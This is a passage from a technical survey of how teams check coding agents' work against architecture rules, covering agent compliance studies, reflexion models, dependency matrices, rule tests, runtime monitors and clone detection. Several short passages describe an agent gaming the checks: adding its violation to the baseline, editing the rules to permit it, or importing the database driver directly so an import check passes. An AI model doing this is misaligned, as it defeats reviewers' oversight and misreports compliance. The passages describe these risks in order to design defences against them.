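They also checked whether later work broke the rules. After the rules were in place, developers and agents made 7,480 commits, or saved sets of changes, to the code that the rules cover. Of these, 1,728 had a visible trace of a coding agent, such as a line naming it as co-author. Only 14 commits added a confirmed violation: five of the commits with an agent trace (0.29%) and nine of the others (0.16%). In one of the five, the new code imported a graphical toolkit into a layer that was not supposed to use it.

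The difference is not statistically significant. In a comparison within projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times higher for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are consistent with anything from somewhat lower odds to ten times higher. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a firm answer would require about 54,000 commits. Some agents also leave no trace, so their commits are counted as unassisted, which makes the two groups look more alike.

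Both rates are much lower than those in SWE-SHIELD, where a third or more of the patches broke a constraint. But Yu and colleagues picked constraints that were relevant to the issue at hand, while most ordinary commits give no reason to add a forbidden import. The low rates therefore don't show that agents obey context files. The study also checked only import rules that a project had written down, not duplicated functions, unlogged reads or violations of unwritten rules.

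### Letting a model write the checks

ContextCov, the system that Sharma built, translates a whole context file into checks and runs them while the agent works. It first parses the file into a tree of headings and instructions, because the meaning of an instruction can depend on the headings above it. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" should not apply to frontend tests. A language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense alone, and then sorts it by the kind of check it needs:

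- **Commands:** VS Code's instructions forbid `npm run compile`. A wrapper script intercepts the command and blocks it.
- **Code patterns:** Other instructions forbid certain constructions in the source. A program parses each file and searches for them.
- **Structure:** These rules limit where files may go and what they may import. A program builds the dependency graph and looks for violations.
- **Purpose:** The VS Code rule about storage keys is of this kind. File paths and imports don't show which component a key belongs to, so a language model reads the change and judges it.

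Claude Code writes the checks for commands, patterns and structure as short Python programs, tries them on the repository and revises those that seem to raise false alarms. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them. For rules about purpose, ContextCov only warns, because the model that judges them may be wrong. When an instruction is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strict reading, so given "Use pnpm", it blocks three other package managers everywhere. Sharma accepts the resulting false alarms, arguing that they push developers to write clearer instructions.

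The evaluation used 300 tasks from 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. ContextCov produced 788 checks, 93 of them for rules about purpose. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human annotators examined a random sample of 384 and found that 82.8% were real.

During the tasks, the agent received ContextCov's reports and had up to five rounds to respond. Its final patch was free of violations in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when it had only the context file. It also passed the benchmark's tests slightly more often, in 57.3% of tasks compared with 53.0%.

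The compliance figure overstates how well the agent followed the rules, because the same checks were used to give it feedback and to grade its work. An agent that revises its work until the checks pass will score well even where a check misstates the rule. The 12 projects also had no context files from the right period, so a model wrote them from contributor guides and linter settings. Rules written this way are probably easier to check than the rules teams write themselves.

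In a third arm of the experiment, a second language model reviewed the patches in place of the checks, and only 50.3% of the final patches were clean. This number is doubtful because the paper reports exactly the same result, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, for the reviewing model's own assessment of those patches. The paper may have mixed up the two measurements.

In *Language Models as Architectural Gatekeepers*, Lucena, Alves and Brunet (2025) aimed to turn remarks from development discussions into design tests. A design test looks like a unit test and runs with the same tools, but it checks the program's structure, such as whether one class extends another. They gave Codestral, a model specialised in code, 30 rules about six common design patterns, along with documentation for a Java library for querying a program's structure.

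Of the 30 tests that Codestral wrote, 29 compiled, 19 passed on the example projects and 23 checked what the rule required. Nine of the 15 tests with some fault needed changes to at most four lines. The most troublesome were two tests that passed but checked something other than the rule, because a test that wrongly passes can go unnoticed for years. Developers can guard against this by breaking the rule on purpose and seeing whether the test fails. In the shop, somebody could add an import of `data` to `web` in a scratch copy and run the check.

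GPT-4o wrote the rules in this experiment, imitating real review discussions, and the projects were small textbook examples. Actual review comments are likely to be vaguer and to depend more on knowledge of the system. The models are also old by now, so the kinds of error matter more than the error rate.

### Adopting a rule that the code already breaks

When a team first checks its code against the architecture it wants, it may find dozens of violations. If the check fails on all of them, nobody can merge anything until they are all fixed. The team can instead save a list of the existing violations in the repository as a baseline, and fail a change only if it adds a violation that is not on the list. When somebody fixes an old violation, they delete its entry so that the check will catch the violation if it returns.

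Suppose the shop adopts its table of rules after merging the agent's cache. The baseline records that the product page in `web` imports the raw connection from `data`. If an agent later adds the same import to the checkout page, the check fails.

If the baseline records only the number of violations, a change can remove one and add another without failing the check. If it records line numbers, an unrelated edit higher up in the file can make an old violation look new. Recording the importing file and its forbidden target avoids both problems.

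A team can also do without a list and check only the diff, which ContextCov allows. But if somebody moves old code to a new file, its forbidden imports look new. Ghimire and Damian dealt with this by ignoring an import that the same commit had removed elsewhere. Checking only the diff can also miss new violations, because moving a file from `service` to `web` can make its existing imports of `data` forbidden without changing a line in it.

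A baseline lets a team start enforcing a rule immediately, but the check then passes even though the rule does not hold. In the shop, the log stays incomplete as long as the product page's entry remains in the baseline. For an invariant like this one, a baseline only stops the problem from spreading to other files.

Even files on the list can get worse. The product page already imports the raw connection, so an agent could add ten more unlogged reads to it without adding an import, and the check would still pass.

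Agents can also still read the old code, so an agent may be told not to import a package and then see it imported in 107 places. Ghimire and Damian leave the question of whether the agent follows the rule or the code to future work. They recommend writing the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change in the context file. For the shop, that could mean writing that `web` must not import `data`, that the product page still does, and that new code must not copy it.

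Finally, an agent told to make the check pass could add its violation to the baseline. The baseline should therefore change only with a person's approval, and it needs an owner who works on shortening it. In an industrial study that Ghimire and Damian cite, fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later, and the architects often changed the model of the architecture instead of the code. In another, where the check ran automatically as part of the build, developers fixed the violations before each release.

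### Whether written guidance is enough

Writing a rule in a context file takes a minute, while a check takes work to build and maintain. If agents reliably followed the rules they read, most checks would be unnecessary.

*Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) found that giving a model an architecture document substantially improved how well its code conformed to the design. Adding an explicit implementation plan further improved correctness and modularity. This was a single case study in which a person oversaw the model, so the effect may be different for an agent that works alone in a large codebase.

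*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested context files on a larger scale, but it measured whether agents solved their tasks, not whether the code respected the design. Four agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written context files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance. Model-written files lowered it slightly and raised the cost by 20 to 23%. Another controlled study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), also found little or no gain in task success.

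The agents had read the files and acted on them. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The repository overview that many files contain did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the README lacks, such as project-specific conventions, and the shop's dependency rules would qualify.

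In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used 1,650 Claude Code sessions to measure directly how often the agent followed an instruction in its context file. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the comment never appeared. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60 to 68% of functions on the main codebase, depending on how the file was arranged, and in 57% on a larger one.

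McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around, split the text over several files and added a contradictory instruction elsewhere, but none of these changes made a detectable difference. The result on length conflicts with Anthropic's advice, quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, to keep the file under 200 lines because agents follow longer ones less well. The type of task mattered much more. Compliance was 45% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar and 71% when it built a new page of similar size.

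The odds of compliance also fell by about 6% on average with each further function the agent wrote, although the pattern varied between tasks and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. In two thirds of the sessions with a context file, the agent left the comment out at least once.

The experiment used models that are no longer current, and it tested an instruction to comment every function rather than a design rule. That kind of instruction may also be easier to forget than a ban on one import. But it was very simple, and other experiments with written rules had similar results. Sharma's agent left violations in a third of its patches when it had only the context file, and agents in SWE-SHIELD and SWE-Gate often broke constraints they had received in writing.

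Partial compliance with a naming convention may be good enough, but a single query function that doesn't call `audit` leaves the shop's log incomplete. McMillan recommends repeating the rule to the agent during the session and running linters or other automatic checks on the result.

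## Checking dependencies against the intended architecture

The rule that `web` must not use `data` is fairly simple to check automatically. A program lists every import or call in the code and compares the list with the dependencies that the design allows. This is conformance checking, and its classic form comes from Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*. The box-and-arrow diagrams that engineers draw on whiteboards are almost always wrong about the code. Tools can derive an accurate diagram from the code, but it may look nothing like what the engineers had in mind. Their method keeps the engineers' diagram and computes where the code departs from it.

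### The reflexion model

The method has four steps:

1. An engineer draws the intended graph, with a box for each module and an arrow for each intended dependency. For the shop, this is the owners' list of four pairs.
2. A tool extracts the actual dependencies from the code, such as which function calls which.
3. The engineer writes a map that assigns files to modules. In the shop, everything in the folder `web` belongs to the module `web`, and so on.
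4. A program replaces each file in the extracted dependencies with its module, and compares the resulting arrows with the intended ones.

The result is a reflexion model, which sorts the arrows into three groups. A convergence is an arrow in both the design and the code, a divergence is an arrow only in the code, and an absence is an arrow only in the design.

In symbols, let *H* be the set of intended arrows, *S* the set of extracted dependencies between files, and *m*(*x*) the set of modules to which the map assigns file *x*. The arrows found in the code are

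> *M* = all pairs (*p*, *q*) with *p* ∈ *m*(*x*) and *q* ∈ *m*(*y*) for some dependency (*x*, *y*) in *S*

and the three groups are

> convergences = *H* ∩ *M*
>
> divergences = *M* \ *H*
>
> absences = *H* \ *M*

where *M* \ *H* means the arrows in *M* that are not in *H*.

Suppose that the shop has these dependencies after the agent's change:

| File | Uses |
|---|---|
| `web/checkout_page` | `service/orders` |
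| `web/product_page` | `data/connection` |
| `service/orders` | `data/queries` |
| `data/queries` | `data/connection`, `audit/log` |

The map turns these five dependencies into five arrows. One of them runs from `data` to itself, because `queries` uses `connection`. It is not on the owners' list, so by a literal reading of the definitions it is a divergence. The owners therefore have to let every module use itself. The other arrows compare as follows:

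| Arrow | In the design | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `web` → `service` | yes | yes | convergence |
| `service` → `data` | yes | yes | convergence |
| `data` → `audit` | yes | yes | convergence |
| `web` → `data` | no | yes | divergence |
| `service` → `audit` | yes | no | absence |

The divergence shows where the agent bypassed a layer. The program also records the dependencies behind each arrow, so an engineer can select `web` → `data` and find that `product_page` uses `connection`.

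The absence is harmless here because the owners allow `service` to use `audit` but don't require it. If the arrow from `data` to `audit` were absent, nothing in `data` would be writing to the log any more. But that arrow disappears only when `data` has no log calls left. If nine query functions call `audit` and a tenth does not, the model still shows a convergence.

Murphy and colleagues tried the method on much larger systems. A developer who knew Unix memory management, but not NetBSD's version, drew the structure they expected to find in its 250,000 lines of code. The tool extracted over 15,000 calls, but a seven-line map was enough because each line used a pattern to cover many files. The developer computed and revised several models in an hour. One unexpected arrow ran from the file system to the pager. After studying it, the developer concluded that the file system contained optimisations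 that rely on information from the pager, so a divergence can be a deliberate choice that the drawing left out.

At Microsoft, an engineer used reflexion models to prepare a restructuring of Excel, which had over a million lines of code. The engineer recomputed the model several times a day for four weeks, and the map grew to almost 1,000 entries. A reflexion model of a teaching compiler that students found hard to change had divergences between almost all pairs of modules.

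Murphy and colleagues meant the method for understanding a system and wrote that they did not intend it to enforce a structure. Yet when they applied it to a program with a layered design, the divergences identified the few modules that broke the layering. Later tools use the same comparison for enforcement. Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *On the Benefit of Automated Static Analysis*, used one on five systems of 100,000 to 560,000 lines while working with small and medium-sized companies. They reviewed every reported violation with the company and removed the ones it tolerated. Introducing this check and two other kinds of analysis usually took less than one person-hour, but the companies first had to supply a description of their architecture.

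### Dependency structure matrices

A drawing with hundreds of boxes is hard to read. Sangal, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Using Dependency Models to Manage Complex Software Architecture*, replaced it with a dependency structure matrix, a kind of table that engineers first used to put the tasks of product development in order. Each module has a row and a column. A mark means that the module at the top of the column uses the module at the start of the row. After the agent's change, the shop's matrix is:

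| | `web` | `service` | `data` | `audit` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web` | – | | | |
| `service` | X | – | | |
| `data` | X | X | – | |
| `audit` | | | X | – |

If a dependency matrix lists the highest layer first, all the marks in a layered system fall below the diagonal. A call from a lower layer to a higher one puts a mark above the diagonal. Partitioning algorithms look for such an order and group modules that depend on one another in a cycle. Sangal and colleagues ran one on JUnit, a Java testing framework, and it found clean layers, with the user interface separate from the core logic. In jEdit, a text editor with about 800 classes, they saw no such layers at first. Some classes in its top-level package used most of the other subsystems, and most of those subsystems used them in turn.

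The shop's forbidden dependency is below the diagonal, like the permitted ones. Skipping a layer is a downward call, so the shape of the matrix doesn't give it away. The owners have to add design rules, which in this notation are:

```
$root cannot-use $root
web can-use web, service
service can-use service, data, audit
data can-use data, audit
audit can-use audit
```

The tool applies the rules in order, and later rules override earlier ones. The first line forbids every dependency within the system, and the other lines permit the intended ones. With these rules, the tool marks the cell for `web` and `data` as a violation.

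Sangal and colleagues suggest repeating the check as the code changes, much like a regression test, and recording a reason for each rule. If developers have a good reason to break a rule, they must change the rule, which makes the change to the architecture explicit.

### Rules that run as tests

A team can also do without a picture of the whole system and write separate rules. Terra and Valente (2009), in *A dependency constraint language to manage object-oriented software architectures*, designed a small language for this purpose. An architect first defines modules as sets of classes, and then states what they may and may not do. Two of the shop's rules would be:

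```
module Web: shop.web.**
module Data: shop.data.**
module Connection: shop.data.Connection
module ConnectionUsers: shop.data.Queries, shop.tests.**

Web cannot-access Data
only ConnectionUsers can-access Connection
```

The first rule stops `web` from calling anything in `data` or reading its fields. The second allows only the query functions and the tests to access the raw connection. The language has separate rules for other kinds of dependency, such as creating an instance of a class or extending it. An architect can therefore let one module use certain objects but allow only another module to create them.

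Terra and Valente wrote 18 such constraints for a personnel system that a Brazilian government agency uses to manage more than 12,000 employees. In the latest of the three versions they checked, the code broke 12 of the constraints, and they found violations in 194 of its about 2,300 classes.

The language can require a class to extend another class or carry an annotation, which is a label attached to code, but it can't require one class to call another. Terra and Valente left this out because they wanted to restrict dependencies without prescribing how each class works inside. The shop therefore can't write a rule that every query function must call `audit`. It could instead use a framework that logs all reads by any class with a certain annotation, and write a rule requiring that annotation.

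ArchUnit, a library for Java, lets developers write dependency rules as ordinary tests. The shop's rule would be:

```
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..web..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..data..")
```

Like the checks in rust-analyzer, the rule runs with the project's other tests, so a forbidden dependency fails the test run. Import Linter does a similar job for Python, and dependency-cruiser for JavaScript.

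Checks can also work on units larger than classes. Greifenberg, Müller and Rumpe (2015), in *Architectural Consistency Checking in Plugin-Based Software Systems*, developed a rule language with an industrial partner whose applications consist of about 800 plugins. Each plugin has a file that declares which other plugins it requires, so the checker reads those files instead of the source code. If the architects dislike a dependency but have not decided to ban it, a rule can mark it as tolerated, and the developer then gets a warning instead of an error.

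### Which form to use

Rules that run as tests are usually the best way to check agents' changes to a system with a settled design. They need no separate tool or diagram, and each failure points to one rule.

A reflexion model is more useful when nobody is sure the drawing of the intended architecture is right, or when the folders don't follow the design, because the engineer can revise the drawing and the map from code to drawing separately until the result makes sense. Gleirscher and colleagues, citing earlier work, object that matrices and query languages can't describe an architecture independently of its implementation.

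A matrix works best for a large system whose layers nobody has written down. It also exposes cycles, which are easy to miss when people approve dependencies one pair at a time. If module `a` uses `b`, `b` uses `c` and `c` uses `a`, each dependency may look reasonable, but nobody can change or reuse any of the three without considering the other two.

A team could also combine these methods by using a matrix or a reflexion model to work out what its design is, then turning the result into tests.

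### Dependencies that the tool misses

Any such check can only compare the dependencies its tool has extracted. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) tested ten tools on Java code written for the purpose, with 34 types of dependency. On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies in that code and 72% of those in a module of the open-source program FreeMind. The tools differed greatly, and all had room for improvement.

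An arrow between two modules often represents several dependencies, and a tool needs to find only one of them to report the arrow. If a tool missed 23% of dependencies at random, it would miss an arrow with three dependencies only about 1% of the time. But the misses are not random. The study identified ten types of dependency that are hard to detect, and a tool that can't handle a type will probably miss it every time. An agent's small change may contain only one dependency, of a type the tool can't handle.

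The tests are almost ten years old, so the percentages may not apply to current tools. A team can test its own tool on a scratch copy of the code by adding one forbidden dependency of each type the project uses.

Other dependencies leave little or nothing in the source code for a tool to find. Terra and Valente exclude those that arise through reflection, where a program looks up a class or function by name while it runs. Suppose the shop's product page loads a module specified in a configuration file. If that module is `data`, then `web` depends on `data` without importing it. Messages can hide a dependency too. If `web` puts a request in a queue and `data` answers it, both modules import the queue library, but neither imports the other.

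Modules can also depend on each other through a shared database table, which an import check would miss. This is a particular worry with coding agents, because an agent told not to import `data` could instead import the database driver, take the address from the configuration and run the same query. The check would pass with both faults still in place, and the code would no longer have any visible link to `data`.

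The shop can fix this by also restricting the driver, so that only `data` may import it. Terra and Valente describe a system with a similar rule, in which only one module may use the library that stores data. Such a rule would not help with messages, since every module that exchanges them needs the queue library.

### Wrong maps and outdated designs

An incomplete map can hide a violation even if the tool has found every dependency. In the formula for *M*, a file that belongs to no module contributes no arrows. Murphy and colleagues allow this so that an engineer can leave out parts of a system that don't matter for the task. But if an agent creates a folder called `cache` next to `web`, and the map has no entry for it, the new code can import anything and the check will pass. Murphy's tool can list the dependencies that the model leaves out, but a check on agents' changes should also fail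 whenever a new file belongs to no module.

Terra and Valente warn of the same problem with rules that identify modules by class names, because renaming a class can remove it from its module. Gaps in a map can produce false absences too. If the map omitted the file `audit/log`, the arrow from `data` to `audit` would seem to be missing.

Patterns can also match too many files. In the NetBSD example, every file with "pager" in its name belonged to the pager module, whatever the file did. Maps based on folders can also misclassify code. If an agent puts code that builds a web page in the `service` folder, the check treats it as part of `service` and lets it use `data`.

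The intended graph can also be out of date, and the correct response to a violation is then to update the graph.

### Checking the program while it runs

Observing the program as it runs can close some of these gaps. *Detecting Architectural Erosion using Runtime Verification* (Marmsoler and Petrovska, 2019) describes a tool for doing this. An engineer states an architectural rule about events, such as one component calling another, and the tool generates code that reports these events and a monitor that raises an alarm when they break the rule.

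Their example is also an online shop. When a customer adds an item to the basket, the program must create the item, set its price and then set its name. The code set the name first, so the monitor raised an alarm as soon as it received that event. The dependency graph would be the same in either order.

The logging rule in the invented shop would track two kinds of event, database reads and log entries, and require an entry after each read before the request ends. The deadline is necessary because no finite run could violate a rule that an entry must follow "eventually". A monitor attached to the raw connection would raise an alarm the first time any test made the agent's cache load a product it did not already hold, even if nobody had written a logging test for that page. An agent could bypass this monitor by using the database driver directly, but a monitor attached to the driver would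 catch that too.

Marmsoler and Petrovska tried the method on two real systems. For JetUML, a drawing program with about 35,000 lines of code, they wrote ten rules requiring that each element a user adds is created and drawn. They found no violations, but when they tightened the rules to require drawing each element only once, the monitors showed that the program drew elements several times.

The other system manages car batteries. One of its rules allowed it to report a disconnected battery only if two separate components had signalled the disconnection. The monitor found runs that broke this rule, and the researchers' industrial partner confirmed that the written architecture was out of date. Developers had replaced one of the connections it showed with communication over the car's internal network.

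A monitor checks only what happens while it is running, so it can find violations but can't prove that there are none. If no test runs the agent's new code, the monitor can't check that code. A static check covers all the code, including parts that seldom run, so it remains the better choice for ordinary imports. Monitors are worth the extra work for rules like the logging invariant and for dependencies that arise only at runtime.

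### Finding violations without a written design

If nobody has written the design down, the code and its history may still contain clues to it. Suppose 30 of the shop's pages use `service` and only one uses `data`. The exception is suspicious, especially if developers have removed similar imports before.

The study of version histories that Ghimire and Damian cite relied on such clues. Since about four in ten of its alarms were false, a search like this should not block anyone's changes. But it can produce a list of likely rules for someone who knows the system to confirm or reject.

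The method assumes that the usual way of doing something is the intended way, which becomes risky if agents copy existing violations. Once 20 pages import `data`, the import no longer looks unusual, and the search may miss it. It is safer to derive the rules early and write them down, so that they don't shift with the code.

### What developers do with the findings

A correct report of a violation doesn't always lead to a repair. In the industrial study mentioned earlier, more than half of the detected violations were still there after four months.

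Developers seem to respond better when they hear about a violation during code review. In *Warnings*, Li, Liang and Avgeriou (2023) collected 606 review comments about architecture violations from four OpenStack and Qt projects. Developers refactored or removed the code in about 90% of their responses, and they ignored only a few of the comments.

The results are not directly comparable, because reviewers mention the violations they notice and consider worth fixing, while a tool reports all it finds. But timing probably matters too. During review, the author still has the change in mind and no other code depends on it yet. In a system that has been running for years, a repair may affect many other parts, and the person who wrote the code may have left. In the other industrial study, developers who got the results as part of the build fixed the violations before each release, which also suggests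 that timing matters.

Terra and Valente nevertheless expected most architects to run the check overnight. Running it at every build would also report temporary code that developers add for debugging. For coding agents, running it on each pull request is a good compromise, because temporary code should be gone by the time an agent submits its work. Most projects already run their tests automatically at that point, and the same system can either block a change that violates the design or just notify an architect.

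### Checking each change an agent makes

A full report on an old system may list hundreds of violations that have nothing to do with the agent's work. For a single pull request, the check should compare the dependencies before and after the change and report only the forbidden ones that are new. If *S*₀ is the set of dependencies between files before the change, *S*₁ the set after it, and each file belongs to exactly one module, then

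> new violations = all (*x*, *y*) in *S*₁ \ *S*₀ for which (*m*(*x*), *m*(*y*)) is not in *H*

where *H* now also contains an arrow from each module to itself. For the agent's cache, the result is one pair, `web/product_page` and `data/connection`.

Like a baseline, the comparison has to record dependencies between files, not just between modules. Once the owners have merged the cache, a second page that imports the raw connection adds a new dependency between files but not between modules.

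The check should use the rules and the map from before the change, since an agent could otherwise edit them to permit its own violation. A person should approve any edit to them, as with a baseline.

If an agent renames `web/product_page`, the file's old forbidden import looks new. Version control systems can usually recognise a renamed file, so the check can match the old name with the new one, as long as the file stays in the same module.

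The comparison can also reveal the loss of a dependency that the design requires. If an agent removes the last call from `data` to `audit`, the arrow disappears and the check should report it. This requires a list of compulsory arrows, because the owners' list covers only which pairs are permitted.

Speed is rarely a problem. An early version of Murphy and colleagues' tool needed 40 minutes to compute the model for Excel. After they changed it to store which module each function belonged to, it needed two to four minutes on 1995 computers, not counting the time to extract the dependencies. Greifenberg and colleagues save time by rechecking only the plugin whose dependencies have changed.

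The same shortcut mostly works for source files, because a new dependency normally starts in an edited file. It can fail in languages where the compiler infers types. If a function starts returning a different type of object, the code that calls it can come to depend on a new class without being edited. Extracting the whole graph again avoids this problem.

A useful report gives the two files, the line with the import, the rule and the reason for it. For the shop, it might state that line 12 of `web/product_page` imports `data/connection`, and that pages must go through `service` so that changes to the database don't break them. An agent or a reviewer can act on that without studying the whole design.

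None of this helps with the agent's second price formatter, which doesn't use any other file and so adds no arrow to the graph.

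## Finding components that duplicate existing ones

Catching the agent's second price formatter requires comparing it with the shop's existing code. Researchers have worked on such comparisons since at least the early 1990s. They call code that repeats other code a clone, whether it repeats the text or only what the code does. Most of their tools look for code that people copied and pasted, which is easier to find than a function that an agent wrote from scratch because it missed or ignored the existing one.

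Suppose the formatter in `service` is this Python function:

```
def format_price(cents):
    euros = cents / 100
    return "€" + format(euros, ".2f")
```

### The four types of clone

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, give the usual definitions, which depend on how much the two pieces of code differ:

- **Type 1:** The code is identical except for spacing, layout and comments, as when somebody pastes `format_price` into `web` and adds a comment.
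- **Type 2:** Names and fixed values may differ as well. The pasted function is now called `price_label`, and `cents` has become `amount`.
- **Type 3:** Somebody has also added, changed or removed statements, for example to round the amount first.
- **Type 4:** The code looks different but does the same job.

The border between Types 3 and 4 is vague, because the definitions don't limit how many statements may change. A 1993 definition of Type 4 fits coding agents well. It describes code that does exactly what another function does, possibly because its author was "unaware that there is a function already available".

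No program can find every Type 4 clone without false alarms because, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing. Detectors therefore rely on signs of similarity.

### Text, tokens, trees and graphs

The simplest detectors compare lines of text, usually after standardizing the code's formatting. Others compare tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, such as names, operators and brackets. Tree-based detectors parse the code into a syntax tree, which records how expressions nest inside statements, and look for similar branches.

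*SourcererCC* (2015) introduces a clone detector that counts the tokens in each function and ignores their order. It treats two functions as clones if they share at least 70% of the longer one's tokens. A codebase with *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, too many to compare one by one in a large system. But two functions that share so many tokens must have at least one of their rarer tokens in common, so the detector uses only those to look up candidates. For a function of 20 tokens, it indexes the rarest seven.

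The paper compares the detector with four others on Java code. The table gives the percentage of known clones within the same project that each tool found, and the time it took to process a million lines on a desktop computer:

| Tool | Compares | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3, over 90% similar | Type 3, 70–90% | Type 3, 50–70% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SourcererCC | tokens | 100 | 99 | 99 | 86 | 14 | 1.5 min |
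| CCFinderX | tokens | 100 | 89 | 70 | 10 | 4 | 2.3 min |
| iClones | tokens | 100 | 57 | 84 | 33 | 2 | out of memory |
| NiCad | text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 6 | 4 min |
| Deckard | trees | 59 | 60 | 76 | 31 | 12 | 72 min |

Deckard's poor results probably come from an outdated Java parser, since it did much better on C. But every tool found few of the clones that were only 50 to 70% similar.

Three judges checked 390 of the pairs that SourcererCC reported and accepted 91%. The false alarms included unrelated functions that call the same library in similar ways, and unit tests that consist of similar lists of assertions.

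Some detectors build a dependence graph of the statements inside a function, with an arrow wherever one statement uses another's result or runs only if another's condition holds. Swapping two independent statements leaves the graph unchanged, so this method can detect some rewritten duplicates that a text comparison would miss. However, searching for matching parts of large graphs is slow. Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009), in *Do Code Clones Matter?*, rejected several tree and graph methods for a study of commercial systems because the methods did not scale, or because no suitable grammar existed for an old language such as Cobol.

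### Comparing the shop's two formatters

Suppose the agent's formatter in `web` is:

```
def price_label(amount):
    return "€" + format(round(amount / 100, 2), ".2f")
```

This is a Type 3 clone. The function in `service` has 20 tokens and the agent's has 22, counting repeated ones each time. They share 14, including `def`, `return`, the euro sign and most of the brackets. A common measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the shared tokens by all the tokens in either function:

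> 14 / (20 + 22 − 14) = 14/28 = 0.5

With a threshold of 0.7, the detector misses the clone. If it first replaces every name with the same placeholder, `cents` matches `amount` and `format_price` matches `price_label`. The functions then share 18 tokens:

> 18 / (20 + 22 − 18) = 18/24 = 0.75

Now the detector reports the clone. Of the tools in the table, NiCad uses placeholders and SourcererCC doesn't. SourcererCC also divides by the length of the longer function, which gives 14/22 = 0.64, so it would miss this pair too.

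In practice, both tools would have skipped these functions, because in the published comparison they ignored anything shorter than six lines, a common minimum. A team that wants to catch duplicated helper functions has to lower this limit, and placeholders can then make different functions look alike. Suppose the shop also has a function that converts grams to kilograms, written just like `format_price` but with a different divisor and unit. It shares 18 of its 20 tokens with `format_price` and scores 18/22 = 0.82, higher than the real duplicate.

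The agent could also have written the formatter like this:

```
def price_label(amount):
    digits = str(amount).zfill(3)
    return "€" + digits[:-2] + "." + digits[-2:]
```

This version writes the number as text instead of dividing it, adds leading zeros if there are fewer than three characters, and puts a point before the last two. For 1250 it also returns "€12.50". Even with placeholders, it shares only 16 tokens with `format_price`, for a similarity of 16/39 = 0.41. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many unrelated short functions. Its syntax tree and dependence graph differ too, because it computes the result differently.

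### Why BigCloneBench is a poor yardstick for Type 4

The percentages in the table come from BigCloneBench, a benchmark of over eight million pairs of Java methods from 25,000 projects. Its builders chose common tasks, such as copying a file (43 tasks in the later version). They searched for methods that might perform each task, and judges decided which ones did. A program then labelled every pair of accepted methods for the same task as a clone. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) calls the clones manually validated but notes that the builders did not inspect each pair.

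The judges could accept a method that also did other things. A method that uploads a file to a server counts as copying a file, so the benchmark treats it as a clone of every other method that copies one. The file-copying task alone produced almost 4.8 million pairs.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 pairs from the least similar category, in which less than half of the text matches. This category makes up 95% of the benchmark, and researchers often use it to test detectors of Type 4 clones. They estimate that in 94% of these pairs, the two methods do not have the same main purpose. In one pair, both methods were supposed to transpose a matrix, but one computed distances between points and the other generated a random graph. The estimate depends on requiring the same *main* purpose, and people disagree about what that is. It falls to 84% if every pair on which the two researchers initially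 disagreed counts as a clone.

None of the five tools in the table found more than 1% of the pairs in this category, but rejecting most of those pairs was correct.

A detector can also get an excellent score without detecting anything. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of reported pairs that are real clones, with recall, the share of real clones that the detector reports:

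> F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of clones reported, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of clones missed. The downloadable version of BigCloneBench labels 8,584,153 pairs as clones and only 279,032 as non-clones, so a program that labels every pair a clone gets an F1 score of 0.98. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that use the benchmark and estimate that the wrong labels could affect results in 128 of them. An F1 score above 0.9 on BigCloneBench is therefore weak evidence that a tool finds Type 4 clones. Their criticism does not apply to using the benchmark for copied code of Types 1 to 3.

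### Embeddings and language models

Newer detectors use embeddings. A model turns each function into a long list of numbers, trained so that functions with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists **u** and **v** are is the cosine of the angle between them:

> cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested seven embedding models on six other collections of functions that do the same thing. On every collection, each model gave a matching pair a higher similarity than an unrelated pair more than 93% of the time, and the rate was usually close to 100%. But several of the collections consist of solutions to programming-contest problems, and solutions to two different problems are probably easier to tell apart than two similar helper functions in one project.

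Choosing a threshold is harder because the best value varies. For one model, it was 0.26 on one collection and at least 0.53 on another. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) shows how badly a fixed threshold can work. GPT-4o summarized each function, and three models compared the summaries using a threshold of 0.8. One model found 31% of the clones and wrongly flagged 16% of the non-clones. Another found 85% of the clones but flagged 72% of the non-clones. The third found 93% of the clones but flagged all the non-clones.

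A team can also ask a language model directly whether two functions do the same thing. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025) says that comparing pairs this way doesn't suit large codebases, but searching for the nearest embeddings does. *HyClone* (2025) says that language models miss many Type 4 clones because differences in syntax mislead them, so it combines the model's judgement with running the code. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) points out that the model's answers also have to be consistent. Otherwise, the same pull request could pass the check on one run and fail it on the next.

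### Checking each function an agent adds

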